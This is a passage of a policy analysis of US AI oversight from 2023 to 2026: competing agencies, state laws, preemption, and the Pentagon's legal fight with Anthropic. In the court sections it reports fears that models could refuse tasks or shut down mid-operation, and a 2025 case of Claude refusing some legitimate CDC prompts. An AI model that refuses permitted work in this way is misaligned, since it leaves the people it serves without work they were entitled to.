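4. If it finds that the developer hasn't done enough to reduce the risks to national security, it may prohibit the release.

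The developer could then ask for a second review and appeal to the Commerce secretary, each with a limit of 90 days. A company that lost both reviews and then appealed might wait about nine months for a final answer, a long time in this industry. However, the office could choose not to review a model at all.

The bill gives no reason for choosing Commerce, but its contents suggest that one reason was that the department already had staff who knew the trade in advanced chips. The bill would also have made sellers of these chips and of cloud computing check the identities of their foreign customers, and it defined the chips by the categories in the export regulations, which BIS administers. *Department of Commerce (DoC)*, part of a guide to federal agencies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists standards and the regulation of chip exports among the department's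 main ways of influencing AI.

The senators' bill also kept some features of the coordinating body on their list. The new office would have worked with eight other parts of the government, including the NSA, CISA, BIS and NIST, and each would have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill required the head of the office to have national security experience, but it required AI expertise only among the staff. CISA would have led work on cybersecurity standards for developers.

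The bill allowed NIST's safety institute to offer advice and technical help to developers and the new office, but gave it no vote on whether a model could be released. Companies could therefore have kept working with the institute without treating it as a regulator. But the people with the most experience of testing models would not have made the release decision.

A more serious problem was the Commerce Department's mission, which the Future of Life Institute describes as focused on economic growth and competitiveness. The bill gave the commerce secretary the final decision on appeals. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over nuclear power. An independent agency would have avoided the problem, but it would have taken longer to build and might have been harder to get through Congress.

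The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Romney had already decided not to run for re-election.

### What policy experts said about companies' influence

Public statements don't fully show what companies want. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues sought better evidence through 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people from American civil society (including think tanks and a foundation) and four with experts at European and British think tanks.

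The study examined regulatory capture, which it defines as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and picked the ones that mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, in private meetings or at dinners, for example | 13 |
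| Academic capture | Influence research through funding, jobs and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought AI companies weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't found a reliable way to make money. Another said legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. These are only two opinions, but they count against the popular theory that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing to keep rivals out.

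Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobbied against rules for general-purpose AI. Some interviewees said that companies pushed for rules on individual uses of AI, as IBM had done openly, to avoid rules on the models themselves.

None of the experts interviewed said that companies were seeking capture through governance structures, the study's term for how the institutions of regulation are set up. Companies could still have been venue shopping, because capture requires a result that harms the public, and a company can try to move an issue to a friendlier agency without causing harm. The interviewers also asked what companies wanted and how they pursued it, without focusing on which agency they preferred. Several companies had in fact publicly named their preferred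 agencies the year before.

The sample was small and not random, and the researchers didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing people a list of channels may also have reminded them of some they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The counts are best read as a measure of what informed outsiders noticed in early 2024. Most of these outsiders did not think American AI policy had been captured.

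A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched news articles about large AI events for signs of corporate influence. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Using news coverage avoids relying on a few experts' memories, but it misses what companies do quietly.

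### Which of these preferences were venue shopping?

Several bodies could have gained authority over AI in 2023, so the first of the four conditions for venue shopping is met in every case. Most of the actors also named a body they preferred and tried to persuade officials to use it. They differ mainly on the third condition, which is whether they chose the body partly for the decisions they expected it to make.

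Among the companies, Google and IBM are the clearest examples of venue shopping. Google predicted that a new agency would write rules that fit poorly with how people use AI. IBM wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and existing regulators had little power to do anything else. Both companies were trying to keep AI with the existing agencies. Venue shopping doesn't require bad faith, and they may well have been right about which arrangement would work best.

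Marcus qualifies for the opposite reason. He wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration because it would make developers justify their products before release, and so would probably stop some that existing agencies would allow. Gladstone AI also qualifies, because it wanted an agency that could refuse permission to train a model.

The case that OpenAI and Microsoft were venue shopping is weaker than their critics suggest. Altman and Smith described the powers they wanted in some detail but said much less about who should hold them, so they seem to have cared more about the rules than about which agency enforced them. A licensing agency could have favoured their companies by setting thresholds above their current products or demanding paperwork that only large companies could afford, and Altman's offer to recommend staff also gives the critics some support. But this doesn't show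 that they chose a new agency because they expected it to be friendly, and a new agency would have had no record for them to judge by.

On this evidence, Anthropic's request doesn't meet the third condition. Better measurement at NIST would have helped a strict regulator as much as a lenient one. An effective voluntary institute might have made a regulator with compulsory powers seem less urgent, but nothing in the memo suggests that Anthropic wanted this.

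Bullock and colleagues had no preferred venue. The Romney group eventually chose one, but for months it was open to four very different venues for much the same powers. People who expect one agency to be much friendlier than another don't usually leave the choice open for that long.

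## 2025: the renamed safety institute and the contest between federal and state rules

The US AI Safety Institute was in a weak position when President Trump took office in January 2025. No law had established it, and its name fit the previous administration's priorities better than the new one's. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation. Days later, Britain renamed its own safety institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation. The Trump administration was also planning layoffs at NIST that could have gutted the American institute. Fortune (2025) noted that this would fit poorly with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

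### What companies wanted from a federal home

That month the White House asked for public comments on a planned AI Action Plan. In its response, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily share information about their models with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. The Commerce Department would oversee the scheme with the White House's AI adviser, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The scheme would give companies a single "front door" to the government, classified intelligence about threats and an easier route to federal contracts. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, but acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

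In 2023 Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that could revoke a developer's licence. OpenAI may have changed its mind since then, or it may have asked for what it thought this administration would grant. Either way, its proposal meets all four conditions for venue shopping. The company wrote that it wanted federal oversight to come with relief from state rules.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, but not as a reward for taking part in testing. Google wanted Commerce and NIST to lead voluntary evaluations, and foreign governments to accept the results so that companies wouldn't have to repeat them in each country. It also recommended aligning policy with ISO 42001, the standard the European Commission had found unsuitable for the AI Act.

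Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to keep the institute in the Commerce Department and have NIST design national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. It thought testing should eventually become mandatory if evidence showed that AI posed critical security risks. Microsoft also supported NIST, according to Axios (2025).

| Company | Federal home for frontier models | State laws on frontier models | Chip export rules |
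|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Commerce, as a voluntary "front door" | Relief for companies that take part | Put more countries in the least restricted group |
| Google | Commerce and NIST, for voluntary evaluations | Preempt them | Reduce the burden on American cloud providers |
| Anthropic | The institute, kept in Commerce; NIST to design tests | No request for preemption | Tighten them |

The companies agreed on Commerce as a place to test models but disagreed about its export controls. Google and Anthropic both wanted more resources for BIS, the department's export-control office, but Google wanted it to ease restrictions on American companies, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales.

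### The same office under a new name

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out six tasks for the centre. The department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) sets out the old institute's goals. A summary by the American standards organisation ANSI, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), describes the range of risks the institute covered.

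| Subject | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | "Potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Evaluations and ways to reduce risk | Measuring and improving security; help with voluntary standards |
| Public safety and individual rights | Included, alongside national security | Not among the six tasks |
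| Rivals' AI systems | Not among the stated goals | Assess their capabilities and adoption; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A global network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; secure American dominance of AI standards |

The office stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work with the security agencies. Commerce described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given it much the same role for testing. Lutnick gave it no power to make companies cooperate.

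NIST had started to remove some subjects before the institute was renamed. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* describes a new agreement that NIST sent to the institute's outside scientists in March. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and it omitted an earlier task on labelling AI-generated content. The scientists were to make reducing "ideological bias" a priority instead.

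In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a new image often brings in new institutions. Here officials changed the image of the work but left it in the same institution. The change may even have saved the office, since an administration hostile to "safety" could support testing for cyberattacks and Chinese backdoors. Lutnick's explanation left the new priorities partly unclear. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, noticed that Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

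NIST also kept some of the older subjects. When it relaunched its AI consortium under a new name in 2026, it planned six working groups, including one on risks and impacts and another on bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop.

### Why safety groups talked about China

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He also asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. His reading was generous, since the announcement had dropped individual rights, but his group wanted the testing to continue and had little to gain by calling the renaming a defeat.

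Other groups had already changed their language in March. The Center for AI Policy opened its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by strongly agreeing with the White House about American leadership, then warned that current AI was "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made denying advantages to adversaries one of the main themes of its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). Later that year, Americans for Responsible Innovation framed the difficulty of explaining models' behavior as a national security risk.

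These groups were writing to officials whose stated aim was to keep America dominant in AI, so they had a tactical reason to talk about security. The arguments may still have been sincere, since safety advocates had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for years. They could now also point to a Chinese example. Anthropic had found that DeepSeek's R1, a model anyone could download, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made the malicious purpose clear. Advocates could use that result to defend a government testing office without mentioning safety.

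The new language offered nothing to people whose main concern was discrimination or individual rights. It also strengthened the argument for giving the work to the security agencies, which could claim to be better suited than a standards institute to handle a possible weapon. In 2026 that argument became a serious threat to CAISI's role.

### What the Action Plan gave Commerce

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and other agencies. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors and for Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to AI risks. The plan gave other parts of Commerce work on chip tracking, export controls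 and sales of American AI abroad.

Anthropic said many of the White House's recommendations reflected its submission. OpenAI got much of the "front door" it had asked for, but not the liability protection. The White House recommended steering AI-related money away from states with burdensome rules, while respecting states' right to pass "prudent laws". It also wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to check whether state rules interfered with the FCC's work.

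A year later, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. It found that the administration had produced a finished public result for seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. It could not check the other 33 from public evidence. The think tank considered model evaluation one of the more advanced areas, citing CAISI's assessments of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It could not find public evidence of how agencies were using the results.

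### Hawley and Blumenthal choose the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a different agency, the Energy Department, to handle AI testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on September 29, 2025, would have set up a testing programme there for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and training data. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day.

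Taking part in the programme would have been enough to avoid the ban on release, even without passing its tests. The department would have collected evidence on dangers such as loss of control and then proposed a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year. The programme would have been weaker than the licensing by an independent body that the same senators proposed in 2023, but much stronger than CAISI's voluntary agreements.

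When the senators announced the bill, they argued mainly that companies were releasing untested products and that Congress needed better information about the risks. Those arguments support compulsory testing, but they don't explain the choice of the Department of Energy. The best case for the department is its national laboratories, which have powerful computers and staff with long experience of classified weapons research. The bill also provided for classified testing.

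The Energy Department had its own stake in AI, however. By the time the bill appeared, it had identified 16 federal sites that might host AI data centres. It had also inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work on developing nuclear technology, so putting AI oversight there could recreate the commission's old conflict of interest. The senators may have thought the laboratories' expertise was worth the risk, or they may have trusted Energy more than a Commerce Department that had just promised to free innovators from regulation. Their public arguments don't show which. Congress has not passed the bill.

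### California and New York as alternative venues

On the day the senators introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law on frontier models. Safety advocates had good reason to try the states, because Congress had passed none of the bills they wanted. California had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have their headquarters there. In terms of the expected-gain rule, advocates were more likely to win in California than in Congress, and a win was worth nearly as much, because a developer that writes a safety policy for California will probably use it everywhere.

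The advocates' first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on a model's size and cost instead of how people used it. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to SB 53.

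| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same group |
| What they must publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks; a report on each new frontier model | Similar safety information |
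| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial services department |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law lets officials block a model, and California's maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. But both laws let their states punish a company for withholding information or breaking its own published safety commitments, which CAISI cannot do. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The advocates won by asking for less than they wanted in a friendlier venue than Congress.

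The companies disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. In August, OpenAI had sent Newsom a version of its March proposal, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower exception, which lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict. A CAISI agreement doesn't excuse a developer from the rest of the law.

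Other companies and investors put money into elections. Meta set up a political group in California that August, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a national one called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. In November, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Opponents of the state laws had followed advocates into state politics, then tried to stop states from regulating AI.

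### The moratorium fails in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Republican leaders were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority but requires every provision to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

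Members of both parties opposed the proposal. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with Cruz but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December.

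Many of the objections concerned laws to protect children, consumers or musicians, which a broad moratorium could also have blocked, so the defeat doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier models. Companies that wanted relief from a few frontier-model rules had ended up with a proposal that threatened many popular state laws.

### What the December order told each agency to do

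Trump responded on December 11 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gave several agencies a way to challenge the states.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
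| Commerce Department | Publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws and those Justice should consider challenging | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce's telecommunications office | Make states with those laws ineligible for some remaining broadband money, as far as the law allows | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal agencies | Consider making grants depend on states not passing or enforcing such laws | None |
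| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | Begin within 90 days of Commerce's list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

The order didn't preempt any state law by itself, as the law firm Baker Botts (2026) explained. A president can't cancel a state law, so each task depended on a judge, an existing federal power or Congress. Some tasks also depended on each other. For example, the FCC's deadline didn't start to run until Commerce had published its list.

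California and New York were most exposed to the order's disclosure provisions. Commerce had to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to reveal information, and the FCC's standard could have replaced state reporting rules. The Federal Trade Commission's task was better suited to targeting a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump said might force models to produce false results.

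With this order, Commerce became responsible for both parts of OpenAI's proposal. CAISI ran the voluntary testing, and the secretary was responsible for identifying state laws to challenge. But the order didn't limit relief from state laws to companies that agreed to testing, so it gave developers no new reason to cooperate with CAISI.

### What followed, up to December 2026

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. In August it filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's xAI in a federal lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government argue its view in a case between other parties. The order had told White House advisers not to propose legislation preempting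 child safety protections, but that limit didn't stop the department from intervening in court.

In July, the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws it considered ideological. The proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's legislators had postponed the law in August 2025, more than three months before the order, so they already had their own doubts.

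The Wilson Center's audit, which covers the period to late August, credits the administration with creating a process to identify objectionable state laws and linking that process to grants. It doesn't mention a published list. Withholding the broadband money and the FCC's deadline both depended on that list.

The order didn't stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, and California's law took effect on schedule on January 1. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order could still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, but that would be hard to detect.

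In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department now has one team challenging state AI rules and another using federal law against people who misuse the technology.

The administration also went back to Congress, which alone could pass the broad preemption it wanted. In March 2026 it asked for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but preserve state powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and state purchasing. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a trade somewhat like OpenAI's, but with mandatory duties. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not regulate model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House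 Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison joined the appeal. His office is responsible for defending the state's laws, including the nudification ban that the Justice Department had opposed in court a month earlier.

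## 2026: Pentagon and export-control powers used on AI companies

At the start of 2026, Congress still hadn't given any agency general power over frontier models, so officials who wanted to control AI companies had to use laws written for other purposes. Two years earlier, Bullock and colleagues had identified export controls and conditions on federal contracts as likely candidates. In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration used its powers over both exports and government purchasing against Anthropic.

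### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

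Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce these limits, because it had no technical means of doing so and couldn't see what military users asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not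 anticipated. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

The disagreement was partly about who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon's clause would have left those limits to the law, and so to Congress and the courts. Anthropic thought the law had fallen behind and wanted to set the missing limits by contract.

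On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

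Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

No American company had ever received such a designation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth relied on two laws about government purchasing. Congress passed one in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge a decision under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On March 9, Anthropic filed suit there and also challenged the use of the 2010 law in San Francisco, where it has its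 headquarters.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Exclude a supplier's products from its information systems |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
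| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the two laws were separate authorities. The company could therefore win in San Francisco and still be shut out of the Pentagon.

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted an "approval role" in operations and was increasingly "hostile" in the press. Michael later said the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic had stated there that the military would have to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits.

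By the time Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that a delivered model doesn't change and that the company can't access it. The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss such views.

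Much of the case depended on why the Pentagon had acted. The government said it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had turned down the contract quietly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it until it refused the new clause. Lin replied that the same two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument reached the newspapers, and Michael had complained in his memo about the company's public statements. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

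Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk and that the Pentagon had made procedural errors, which it conceded. The law allows an exclusion only if milder measures aren't reasonably available, and the record didn't show which ones the Pentagon had considered. In the same ruling, Lin blocked Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

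A month later the D.C. Circuit sided with Hegseth. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models would shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. It rejected the retaliation claim.

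The majority's worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote access, because training can lead a model to refuse a task. Something similar happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency wasn't using the version built for national security work, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

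Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the 2018 law's definition of a risk.

The courts differed partly because of the wording of the laws, since it is easier to show that someone might tamper with a product than that an adversary might. The wording doesn't explain why they disagreed about retaliation, which both considered on much the same events. The D.C. Circuit judges had signalled their view in April, when their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

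The majority also deferred more to the Pentagon. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The April order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

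It seems to have mattered who was judging, as with the bank examiners that Agarwal and colleagues studied, but the comparison is much rougher here. Lin was reviewing more than the designation, and a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is harder to defend as a precaution than a decision to remove Claude from military systems.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors supply, but didn't let it cut Anthropic off from other agencies or from contractors' other work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C.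 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened the meaning of a supply-chain risk and left contractors with less certainty.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by December 5, and the designation under the 2018 law still applied.

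### Mythos and the rest of the government

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, its new model, Mythos, led it to work with other parts of the government that Trump had told to stop using its products. Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as Gold recounts in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work.

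Mythos alarmed officials because the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Somebody who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can repair it or use it to break in, and whoever finds it first has the advantage. The government therefore had reason to want the model for itself and to keep it away from everyone else. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, Mythos strengthened the image of AI as a weapon, and that image soon affected how officials treated a commercial product.

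Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei held talks at the White House about working together. News reports around then said NASA and the NSA had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the department's lawyers defended the designation. Lin treated such cooperation as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage.

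In early June, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that it had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Trump later told Axios that he no longer viewed Anthropic as a national security threat, but the Pentagon kept the designation.

Anthropic's lawsuits meet the four conditions for venue shopping. The courts had the power to overturn the Pentagon's decision, and the company sued in the hope that they would. Opponents of nuclear power did much the same in the 1970s. But Anthropic could choose the court for only one of its cases, which it filed in its home city and won. The 2018 law required it to file the other in Washington, where it lost.

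Going to court also let outsiders take part. Former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Clearinghouse's docket lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters didn't persuade Katsas and Rao, though a coalition that broad might have had considerable influence in Congress.

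It is less clear whether Anthropic was also looking for allies when it offered Mythos to other agencies. White House support would help in a dispute with the Pentagon, but Mythos was a powerful hacking tool, and Anthropic had good reason to warn the government about it anyway.

Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, which Lin accepted he had every right to do. Instead, he chose measures that would hurt Anthropic well beyond the contract, after threatening to use a law with the opposite effect. He chose among these powers for their consequences, but they all belonged to the Pentagon or the president, so he wasn't moving the decision to a friendlier institution. Using the 2018 law did guarantee a hearing in the D.C. Circuit, but nothing in the public record suggests he chose it for that reason.

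### How an export rule stopped a domestic release

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. Access to Mythos remained tightly restricted, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Fable had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had spent weeks testing them with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

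The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Press accounts disagree about the order of events. Gold places the president's June order on voluntary reviews of frontier models after the export controls, but Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Commerce therefore acted ten days after the president chose a voluntary approach, although the framework for those reviews wasn't ready until August.

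An export rule could shut down a product in the United States because of how several things fit together:

1. The rule behind the directive, section 744.22(b), is meant to keep American products away from certain foreign military intelligence services. BIS can use it by writing a letter to one company, without publishing a rule first.
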